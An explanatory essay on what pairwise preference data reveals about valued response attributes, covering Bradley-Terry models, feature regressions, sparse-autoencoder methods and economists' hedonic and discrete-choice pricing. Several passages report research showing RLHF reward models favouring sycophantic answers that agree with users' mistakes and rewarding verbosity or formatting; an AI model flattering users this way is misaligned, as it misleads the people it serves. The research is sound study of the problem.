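# What pairwise preference data rewards when the attributes of responses come bundled

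## What does it mean for preference data to reward an attribute?

Preference data records people's choices between texts. A rater (or annotator) reads a prompt and two responses, usually written by language models, and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, called the label, make up a preference pair. AI developers train chatbots on thousands of these pairs so that the chatbots write more of what people choose. Researchers also want to learn from the pairs which attributes of a response, such as accuracy, brevity or warmth, the data rewards, and by how much. This is difficult because raters choose between whole responses, and the attributes of a response vary together.

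Suppose someone asks how many times Spain has won the European football championship. One response is a single line, "Three times, in 1964, 2008 and 2012." The other lists four titles in bullet points, each with the beaten finalist, ending with the 2024 win over England. The rater picks the second response, which is longer, better formatted and more accurate, since the first misses the 2024 title.

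A rater who checked the years would choose the list, but so would one who checked nothing and likes bullet points, or one who takes length as a sign of effort, and all three would leave the same label. Asking raters how much better the winner is doesn't reveal their reasons either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which annotators graded each preference as slightly better, better or much better. Their instructions call for "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and also when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. The instructions put correctness ahead of formatting when the two conflict, but in the football pair they agree. The annotators also wrote a sentence or two of justification. About 49% of these texts contained words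 to do with correctness, about 50% words to do with clarity and format, and 31% words to do with length. Those shares add up to 130%, so many annotators gave more than one reason for a choice.

### How a preference dataset comes about

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the origin of a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(response A, response B | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, A, B)

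Each item of pairwise preference data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely.

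Only the last factor depends on what raters like. The first two are decisions by whoever builds the dataset, and they limit what we can learn from the labels. If the two responses never differ in some attribute, we can't tell whether people care about it, however many labels we collect. Movva and colleagues call the attributes that do differ a dataset's measurable preferences. They compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses were sampled from 21 models at a setting that makes output more random, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and the responses differ in content while their style is fairly constant. A researcher studying how people feel about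 refusals would learn much more from PRISM than from Community Alignment.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces to the prediction of matches between players. Each player has a strength, and the difference in strength determines the odds. For texts, each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and

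P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give an even choice. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Real choices may not fit this model. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the model in such cases gives the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs in the data, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So when the model is only an approximation, changing which responses get compared can change the fitted scores even if raters' preferences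 stay the same. Sun points out that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Interpreting weights requires more than the right order, because a weight is a magnitude.

A reward model is a neural network that computes r from the text. The one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is a language model with 70 billion parameters and an added layer that converts its internal representation at the end of a response into a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's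 starting point. Everything the raters cared about can affect the language model only through that one score. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things the score compresses.

### The basic regression

To find out what is inside the score, researchers replace the neural network with a sum that a person can read. They choose some features, meaning measured quantities that stand for attributes: a word count, the number of bullet points, the verdict of a fact-checker, or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a few nameable parts. If the score is a weighted sum of features f₁ to f_K, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

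log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁ · (f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + w_K · (f_K(A) − f_K(B)).

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. Each w is a weight, which logistic regression estimates from the labels.

Researchers usually rescale each feature difference so that its standard deviation across the dataset is 1. A weight of 0.5 then means that a difference larger by one standard deviation raises the log-odds by 0.5, with the other features in the regression held fixed. That multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and moves an even choice to about 62%. The same weight does less to a lopsided choice: it takes 90% to 94%. (Movva and colleagues write that such a step multiplies the log-odds by the exponential of the weight. In their equation it multiplies the odds.)

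Rescaling also makes each weight depend on how much the attribute varies in the dataset. For example, raters in two datasets might respond identically to length, with each extra hundred words adding 0.2 to the log-odds that a response is preferred. If the standard deviation of the length difference is 100 words in one dataset and 300 in the other, the standardised weights are 0.2 and 0.6. A reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the second group cares three times as much about length, when the length gaps in its response pairs just vary more.

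Anything that depends only on the prompt drops out of the equation. A question's topic and difficulty are the same for A and B, so their difference is zero and the regression can't estimate a weight for them. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt also leaves every predicted choice unchanged, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, conclude that the data can identify only differences in reward. Preference pairs therefore cannot show that both answers to a question were bad. The prompt can still matter by changing how much people value a feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. A regression with a single weight for conciseness averages over the two.

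Response position, by contrast, differs within the pair. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, either because they favour what they read last or because stronger models happened to supply more of the second responses. Analysts deal with this by adding a constant to the equation or shuffling the order of the responses.

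### Association, valuation and behaviour

Once an attribute has a weight, "the data rewards the attribute by that much" can refer to three quantities. A small invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose raters care only about accuracy. In every pair, exactly one response is accurate and exactly one has bullet points. Raters pick the accurate response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 2 on accuracy. The stronger of the two models tends to use bullet points, so the response with bullet points is also the accurate one in 80% of pairs. It therefore wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 73% of the time. A regression on bullet points alone gives them a weight of about 1, even though raters are indifferent to them.

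That weight is the association in the dataset. In new pairs from the same source, voters will choose the response with bullet points 73% of the time. The association is the right quantity for predicting those votes or for listing how chosen responses differ from rejected ones.

The rater's valuation of bullet points is how much adding them to a response, with everything else unchanged, changes the probability that the rater chooses it. Here it is zero, since the rater still picks either of two equally accurate answers 50% of the time when one has bullet points. The regression missed this because it left out accuracy, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the valuation using potential outcomes, a framework from causal inference. Each rater has a choice they would make for every possible pair of texts, but the dataset contains only their choice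 for the pair they saw. Inferring the other choices requires assumptions about how prompts, responses and raters were brought together, as well as data in which the attributes sometimes vary independently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give completeness and conciseness as attributes that seldom do, since a complete answer is rarely short.

Real data shows the same gap. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points at equal length. The pairs suggest that such responses lost because they brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it, at the expense of the answer. For example, when asked how a beginner can build a website, the winning response starts with the site's purpose and audience, while the losing one starts with the environmental impact of having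 a website and recommends a host that runs on renewable energy. Reading the weight as a valuation would mean that the annotators dislike environmentalism, which would be odd for a group of whom 75% place themselves in the political centre or on the left. We can't tell from the weight how they would judge a remark on sustainability in reply to a question about, say, home heating. Anyone who writes guidelines for a chatbot, or wants to know whether people would miss the bullet points, needs the valuation.

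What training on the data does to a model's behaviour is a further matter, because it depends on the model as well as on the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised version of RLHF that reaches its optimum exactly. Training then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. From this they derive the change in how often any attribute g appears. For weak optimisation it is approximately

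change in g ≈ β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance runs over the responses that the starting model would write to the prompt.

In the invented example, suppose the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, giving 2 points for accuracy and none for bullet points. Suppose also that the starting model uses bullet points in half of its answers, and that 60% of those answers are accurate, compared with 40% of the rest. At β = 1, the exact formula raises the share of answers with bullet points from 50% to about 58%. The share rises because the starting model's answers with bullet points are more often accurate, even though no rater wanted bullet points. If the starting model had been equally accurate in both formats, the share would have stayed at 50%. For a given small gap in average reward between responses with and without a yes-or-no attribute, the shift is proportional to p(1 −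 p), where p is the share of responses that have the attribute at the start. A model that starts with bullet points in half of its answers therefore shifts about thirteen times as far as one that starts with them in 2%.

A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, so it may not capture the raters' reasons. Movva and colleagues note that a model can pick up a feature even if it caused no one's choice. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, scoring 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled many answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

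Length shows how easily the three quantities can be confused. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, models trained on preference data wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer than those of models without that training, and users tended to prefer longer replies. The first finding is about behaviour and the second is an association. Neither establishes that users value length for its own sake, since a longer reply may contain more of what they wanted. *PRISM-X* acknowledges that over whole conversations even the direction of causation is unclear, because people may talk longer with a model they already like. A developer doesn't need to know whether users value length to find out whether the next model will be wordier. The developer does need either the reward model and a sample of the starting model's responses, or to train the model and measure the length of its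 replies.

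## How are attributes found in preference data and given a weight?

The basic regression can assign weights only to features included in it. Until recently, researchers listed these by hand. Newer methods use a language model or a sparse autoencoder to derive the list from the data, so they can also find attributes nobody had thought of.

### Attributes named in advance

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human feedback teaches chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses for the AI company Anthropic. They listed 23 features, such as whether a response is truthful, is empathetic or matches the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses on each feature and coded each result as +1, 0 or −1, then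 fitted a single logistic regression to give all 23 features a weight. On pairs not used in the fitting, the regression predicted the chosen response 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

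Sharma and colleagues say these effects hold "all else equal", which here means with the other 22 features equal, so any attribute missing from the list can still vary. A single name can also cover two attributes that people would judge very differently. Agreeing with the user, for example, is good service when the user is right but sycophancy when the user is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with the user from whether the user was right. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4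 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. So some of the weight that Sharma and colleagues found on matching the user's beliefs may come from cases where the user was right, though their truthfulness feature should have absorbed part of that. But in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website whose users compare two models' answers, the gap on invalid moral claims was 23.4 points. These are all raw gaps, with no other attribute held fixed.

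### Principles proposed by a language model

A list of attributes written in advance can't reveal a preference that nobody suspected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to propose the list. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written set of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method infers the principles from the judgements.

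The researchers show a language model many pairs, each with the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the pairs, voting for response A, response B or "not relevant". The researchers drop principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs and rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. To check the final list, they give it to a language model and count how many of the raters' choices it reproduces.

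On small artificial datasets built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the principles often came close to the rules. On real data, the method found some familiar preferences. The response favoured by a principle for numbered lists wins in 62.3% of the Arena pairs to which the principle applies and in 71.6% of those in PRISM. For a principle favouring overly long responses, the figure is about 57% in both. But these are plain win rates, like the 73% for bullet points in the previous section's invented example. They hold no other attributes constant, and Findeis and colleagues say they don't show causality. On AlpacaEval, another set of human comparisons, some of their constitutions included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which they doubt any annotator followed consciously.

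A constitution also lacks weights. If one principle favours A and two favour B, the list doesn't determine which response should win. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of settling such conflicts, using three datasets and six language models. Given the same principles, a language model acting as judge and a majority vote among the principles agreed on only 73% of pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of the human choices and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge filled the gaps with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy doesn't come from the constitution. Even a single principle is ambiguous. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they voted the same way about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for one model run twice.

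### Features learned from the differences between responses

Movva and colleagues find features with a sparse autoencoder and use regression to give each one a weight. They apply this method, called WIMHF after the title of their paper, to seven datasets. These include Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, and pairs of Reddit comments in which upvotes determine the winner.

They first remove prompts that have an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may dominate the choice between responses and they doubt that their representation of the text captures it. They would probably have removed the question about Spain's football titles. The weights therefore come from conversations in which accuracy is less likely to decide which response is preferred, although a response about travel or religion can still get its facts wrong.

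They then convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers computed by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting B's embedding from A's cancels much of what the two have in common and leaves a description of how they differ, but one that nobody can read. The sparse autoencoder re-expresses it as a sum:

embedding(A) − embedding(B) ≈ z₁ · v₁ + z₂ · v₂ + … + z₃₂ · v₃₂.

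Each v is a direction that stays the same for the whole dataset, and each z is the value of one feature for one pair. The value is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Training chooses the directions so that the sum comes as close as possible to the true difference while only about four of the 32 values are non-zero for a typical pair. This restriction makes the features readable, because each has to stand for a difference that recurs in many pairs. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation without this restriction, about 5 of 32 features got a name that passed their test, compared with about 20 for the autoencoder.

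This step doesn't use the raters' choices. The autoencoder finds the ways responses differ most, which may not be the ways that matter to raters. An attribute that barely changes the embedding, such as one wrong date in a long answer, is unlikely to get its own feature. Using 32 features is also a judgement call. On Community Alignment, increasing the number to 128 raised the count of distinct, nameable features from 24 to 72 but didn't improve predictions of raters' choices.

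To name a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They then give a second language model only the name and 300 other pairs in which the feature is active, and it judges which response in each pair fits the name better. They keep the name if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

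The test is fairly easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. The average was 0.33, so the verdicts account for roughly 11% of the variation in a feature. This is low partly because the judge can give only three answers while the feature varies continuously. Still, the weight applies to the feature, which a name like "uses Markdown-style formatting" describes only loosely. Movva and colleagues call the names a starting point and advise looking at pairs with a range of feature values.

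### One regression per feature

The last step estimates the weights. For each named feature j, Movva and colleagues fit

log [P(A) / P(B)] = α + β_j · z_j + γ · (words in A − words in B).

Here β_j is the weight they report, and α is a constant. The equation contains one feature and controls only for the difference in word count. Arena has 22 features with usable names, so it needs 22 separate regressions. Sharma and colleagues put all their features into a single regression.

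To make the results easier to read, the researchers convert each weight into a difference in win rate, which is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, at the same difference in length. In Arena, the difference for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) is +19 percentage points. Because the order of the responses is random, this means that the response with more formatting wins about 60% of the time against an equally long one with less. The difference for refusing the user's request is −31 points, so a refusal wins about 35% of the time. Cautious, noncommittal framing is at −21 points, and avoiding sexual or intimate descriptions is at −14.

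These figures overlap, so they can't be added up to show that a formatted answer beats an unformatted refusal by 50 points. A refusal seldom has headings or lists. When one response refuses and the other complies with a neatly formatted answer, the same choice counts towards the weights on refusals and formatting, and probably towards the weight on cautious framing too. Because each regression tests only one feature, the weight also reflects everything that tends to accompany that feature, except length. It therefore measures an association in the dataset. To estimate how much the rater values formatting, we would at least have to compare responses that are equally willing to answer.

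Movva and colleagues did check one such overlap. Many responses that avoid sexual content are refusals, which could by itself explain why people vote against them. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and when they removed every pair in which either response refused. They don't report a similar check for formatting.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, apply the same kind of autoencoder to choices made by AI judges. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge about 27,700 pairs that people had already judged. For a feature that describes fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing, the difference in win rate was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people. Since everyone judged the same pairs, neither the prompts nor the way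 the responses were generated can explain the gap. That makes a comparison between judges easier to trust than either judge's weight alone, but the judges could still differ over something that accompanies refusals rather than over refusals themselves. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their figures as holding the other features constant, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Movva and colleagues.

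### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues test their features by putting all of them into one regression and using it to predict choices on new pairs. They measure success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct against false detections. Given one random pair in which the rater chose A and another in which the rater chose B, AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

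For comparison, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset. Across the five datasets with charted results, the mean AUC is 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for the reward models. On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement from a regression on the full embeddings.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain recovered |
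|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The results behind this average vary widely by dataset. The features do almost as well as the reward model in Arena but miss most of what can be predicted in HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses, so the features can't reflect whether a response fits its prompt. Adding interactions between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the reward model.

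The reward model predicts choices better than the regression does from the same conversations, so the conversations must contain something relevant that the regression leaves out, either another attribute or a way the features combine. If an omitted attribute varies with one of the features, that feature's weight has omitted-attribute bias. For HH-RLHF, the gap in predictive performance is large enough that this bias could be substantial.

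The method did well on other checks. It produced similar features when rerun on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model or random seed. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features whose weights were significant when fitted together with others from the same dataset. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems right, because the raters could judge whether a feature's name was clear and worth following up but not whether its weight was correct. The features also overlap with the reasons that some annotators wrote down.

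### Why good prediction doesn't validate a weight

Features can predict choices nearly as well as a reward model and still have the wrong weights. In the invented example, the raters are indifferent to bullet points, yet a regression on bullet points alone has an AUC of 0.73, better than the 0.672 that Movva and colleagues report for real data. The regression would keep that score on any number of new pairs from the same source.

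Even a model that includes every relevant attribute may not reliably separate the weights of two that nearly always occur together. Suppose that all responses with headings also have bullet points, and vice versa. A weight of 1 on each then gives the same predictions as a weight of 2 on headings and 0 on bullet points. Real attributes overlap less, so the data do favour one split over another, but perhaps only weakly. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with two of their 23 attributes, matching beliefs that the user states explicitly and matching beliefs that the user only implies. The estimated weights of these two had the strongest negative correlation of any pair, so the data supported a higher weight on one if the other was lower. The researchers judged the separate weights potentially unreliable and reported the combined effect.

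A harder problem is that the same differences between texts can be divided into features in many ways. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several methods of extracting 32 features. PCA produced 4 that people could interpret and the sparse autoencoder produced 18, but the two full sets predicted GPT-5.1's choices almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.61. *From Weights to Words* (2026) similarly found that the interpretable features from another method predict held-out choices at least as well as PCA. Interpretable features therefore need not be less accurate, but accuracy is also no reason to prefer one set of features, with its weights, over another. Selecting for accuracy can even favor features that people can't interpret. The best predictors in the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues came from a neural network trained on the judges' choices. They reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but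 at most 6 of their 32 features were interpretable.

Clifford and colleagues had two language models each derive a constitution, or set of principles, from PRISM, and chose a case in which the two constitutions predicted new choices about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. One constitution favours responses that show understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships or fully embody a character. The other favours inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice on cash flow. Someone who read only the first would form a different idea of what PRISM's raters value than someone who read only the second. Findeis and colleagues had warned of this possibility, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

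A feature's weight also depends on which other features are in the regression. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of their own 50 features had significant weights, but only 34 did when the other method's features were added to the same regressions. The raters' choices had not changed, so some of what the nine lost features seemed to explain could equally be attributed to the added ones. Fitting features one at a time hides such overlaps. On Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 named features are significant when fitted this way, partly because the dataset is large enough to detect small effects. But *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an abstract on what appears to be an earlier version of the method, reports that five to ten concepts account for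 much of the signal predictable from embeddings, so many of the 29 weights may reflect the same few differences.

A proper test of a method requires data whose attributes are already known, and *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) comes closest to providing one. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin ask a language model how two texts differ, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a statistical model that turns the answers into a score for each text on each attribute. They tested this method on 200 job application letters they had generated with 16 planted attributes, such as years of experience and level of education. It found all 16, while a strong language model that read all the letters at once found 13.

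That is an impressive result, but it concerns finding attributes, and the researchers made this easier by selecting attributes that were almost uncorrelated with each other and had limited correlation with length. Attributes in preference data aren't separated this way. When Arnaudo and colleagues turned to Reddit debates and used their 29 features to predict which of two replies had changed the poster's mind, they were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% using word count alone. It is therefore hard to interpret how often the persuasive reply scored higher on "concrete illustrations" or "structured rebuttals" without knowing how much longer it was.

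Movva and colleagues write in a footnote that they can't be sure the features affect anyone's choice. They reply, as noted earlier, that a model can learn the features anyway. This is a fair reply about training. A reward model might pick up any feature that predicts the labels, and relabelling pairs that one feature had singled out did change what a reward model learned. The reply is less useful for claims about people, yet the researchers' tables mark features as "preferred" and "dispreferred". Even for training, it shows only that a model could learn a feature. A reward model takes the whole response as input, so if it can recognise accuracy, it may learn to reward accuracy and give bullet points no weight, even if they have a large weight in a regression that includes no other feature.

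## What did economists learn from pricing goods by their attributes?

Economists faced the problem of bundled attributes long before anyone compared chatbots. A house comes with a number of rooms, a school district and a certain amount of air pollution, and a buyer can't pay for these separately. The house has a price but the clean air doesn't. Hedonic regression estimates one. A researcher collects the prices of many houses and fits an equation such as

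price = b₀ + b₁ · rooms + b₂ · air quality + b₃ · distance to the centre + error.

If b₁ is $20,000, houses with one more room sell for $20,000 more on average, given the same air quality and distance. Economists call this coefficient the implicit price of a room. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Court in 1939 and Griliches in 1961, who wanted to measure inflation while the products on sale kept changing. The implicit price plays the same role as the weight in a regression on preference pairs, and is just as tempting to read as the value buyers place on a room.

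### One price curve, many buyers

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, worked out when that reading is right. In Rosen's model, a good is a list of amounts, one for each attribute, and the market sets a price for every possible list that no single buyer or seller can influence. The price needn't rise in a straight line as an attribute increases, because nobody can separate the attributes bundled in a good. For example, two six-foot cars don't replace one twelve-foot car, since their owner can't drive both at once.

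Each buyer has a bid curve, which gives the most they would pay for each level of an attribute while staying equally well off. The curve flattens out because each further unit is worth less to the buyer. The buyer does best at the house where their bid curve just touches the market's price curve. The curves have the same slope there, so the extra amount the buyer would pay for slightly cleaner air equals the extra amount the market charges for it. Each seller has a matching curve, which gives the least they would accept for each design at a given profit, and it touches the price curve from the other side.

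Suppose that air quality z runs from 0 to 10 and adds z² thousand dollars to the price of a house, so the slope of the price curve is 2z thousand dollars per unit. Buyer A chooses a house at z = 2, where the slope is $4,000 per unit, and buyer B chooses one at z = 5, where it is $10,000. Each slope correctly measures how much that buyer values a small improvement at the house they chose, but neither shows what A would pay for air as clean as B's. Moving from z = 2 to z = 5 costs $21,000, and A chose not to pay it. The first extra unit is worth at most $4,000 to A and later ones are worth less, so all three are worth at most $12,000, and possibly much less.

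The price curve also depends on costs. If all builders have the same costs, the price difference between two houses reflects only the difference in their building costs, and buyers with very different tastes choose different points on the curve. If all buyers are alike, the price curve coincides with their shared bid curve and reveals demand. Usually both builders' costs and buyers' tastes vary, and Rosen concludes that implicit prices then "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions".

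### From prices to tastes

Rosen suggested a second step to estimate the demand for each attribute. The researcher computes the slope of the price curve at the house each buyer chose, then regresses these slopes on the amount of the attribute and on buyers' characteristics, such as income. The result should show how much buyers would pay for another unit of the attribute, depending on how much of it they already have.

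Brown and Rosen (1982), in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models*, warned that this method can give badly wrong results (this is Harvey Rosen, not Sherwin Rosen, who wrote the 1974 paper). Brown (1983), in *Structural Estimation in Implicit Markets*, gives the algebra. In the example above, the researcher calculates every buyer's slope as 2z. A regression of these slopes on air quality and income then fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 2 on air quality and 0 on income, whatever the buyers' tastes, because the second step only reproduces the price curve from the first. If the result were read as a demand curve, it would mean that people pay more for additional clean air the more of it they already have, and that income makes no difference.

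A perfect fit would make anyone suspicious, so Brown worries more about milder cases, in which the slope also depends on some other variable and the estimates are only pulled towards the price curve. Brown suspects this happened in a 1978 study of air pollution by Harrison and Rubinfeld. They calculated each area's willingness to pay for less nitrogen oxide from its pollution level and median house value, then regressed the result on pollution and income. Income and house values had a correlation of 0.82 in their data, so the regression may have done little more than reproduce the formula they had used.

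A second difficulty, for which economists usually cite 1987 papers by Bartik and Epple, is that buyers choose the quantity of an attribute and its marginal price together. Someone who cares unusually strongly about clean air moves to a cleaner area, where, on the curve above, each extra unit also costs more. The researcher needs something that changes the price for reasons unrelated to taste. This is hard to find in a single housing market because buyers all face the same curve and differ only in where they settle on it.

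A second market can provide it. Suppose that in another city the slope is 5z, and that a buyer just like A chooses z = 1 there, where an extra unit costs $5,000. We now have two points on A's demand curve, $5,000 at one unit and $4,000 at two, and the curve slopes downwards as it should. This works only if people in the two cities have the same tastes. Brown thinks one market can be enough in principle but several are generally better.

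Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2003), in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*, defend using data from a single market to estimate preferences and question the way economists usually combine data from several. They show that the Brown–Rosen critique relies on a special case in which marginal prices and marginal valuations are both linear. In general, the price curve bends differently from the bid curves because its curvature is a weighted average of the buyers' and the sellers'. As income rises, the average amount chosen and the average marginal price therefore follow differently shaped curves, and a researcher can use the difference to infer preferences. The proof assumes that the unobserved part of people's tastes is unrelated to the traits the researcher observes, which would be hard to check from the same data.

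### Schools that bring neighbours with them

These arguments assume that the researcher has measured every attribute that matters. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2013), in *Hedonic Estimation under Very General Conditions Using Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs*, describe a district whose schools improve for some reason outside the housing market. The better schools attract affluent and educated families. If buyers like having such neighbours, house prices rise for both reasons, and a regression that omits the neighbours attributes the whole increase to the schools. Falling crime and new shops can also make better schools look more valuable than they are, while congestion and higher taxes can make them look less valuable.

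The estimate in this example is wrong even though the improvement was as good as random. Randomness ensures that the improved districts were no different from the others beforehand, but other attributes can still change as a result of the improvement. Rohlfs and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier literature in general, including studies that use natural experiments, such as Chay and Greenstone's 2005 work on air quality and house prices.

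The same researchers estimated what education benefits are worth to military recruits who are close to indifferent about enlisting. These recruits valued a dollar paid into an education account at 24 to 47 cents, and a dollar of direct tuition and stipend support at minus 2 to 8 cents. A regression with a single "education benefits" feature would have combined the two, much as a single feature for agreeing with the user combines good service with sycophancy.

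### Modelling the choice instead of the price

Discrete-choice estimation starts from what people chose, given the alternatives they had. Each house j gives a household some utility, made up of a part V that depends on the attributes and the price, and a random part for everything else. With the usual assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing house j is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V₁) + … + exp(V_J)].

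With only two houses, this becomes σ(V_A − V_B), the Bradley-Terry model. The basic regression on preference pairs is therefore a discrete-choice model, and is more similar to this method than to hedonic regression.

Economists can convert the model's coefficients into money because price is one of the variables. If a unit of air quality adds 0.6 to V and each extra $1,000 in price subtracts 0.2, the household would pay up to $3,000 for the unit.

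The two methods can disagree about the same data. Wong, in *A Tractable Approach to Compare the Hedonic and Discrete Choice Frameworks*, cites a 2002 study by Banzhaf that estimated people's willingness to pay for one change in air quality at $8 with the hedonic method and $18 to $25 with discrete choice. Wong shows how such gaps can arise. Under some simplifying assumptions, the slope of the price curve is a weighted average of buyers' valuations, where a buyer who chooses a house with probability p has weight p(1 − p), so undecided buyers count most and those nearly certain to choose or reject the house count little.

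Suppose half the buyers value cleaner air at $20 and choose a given house with probability 0.95, while the other half value it at $5 and choose the house with probability 0.5. All buyers value a dollar equally. The average valuation is $12.50, but the price slope is about $7.40 because the second group gets more than five times as much weight as the first. If all buyers had the same valuation, the two methods would agree. Wong's paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether this accounts for Banzhaf's figures.

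The same arithmetic applies to win rates in preference data. If raters differ, a small change in an attribute moves the win rate mostly through raters who were nearly undecided. If an attribute matters a great deal, but only to raters who already clearly preferred one response, a small change in it will barely affect the win rate.

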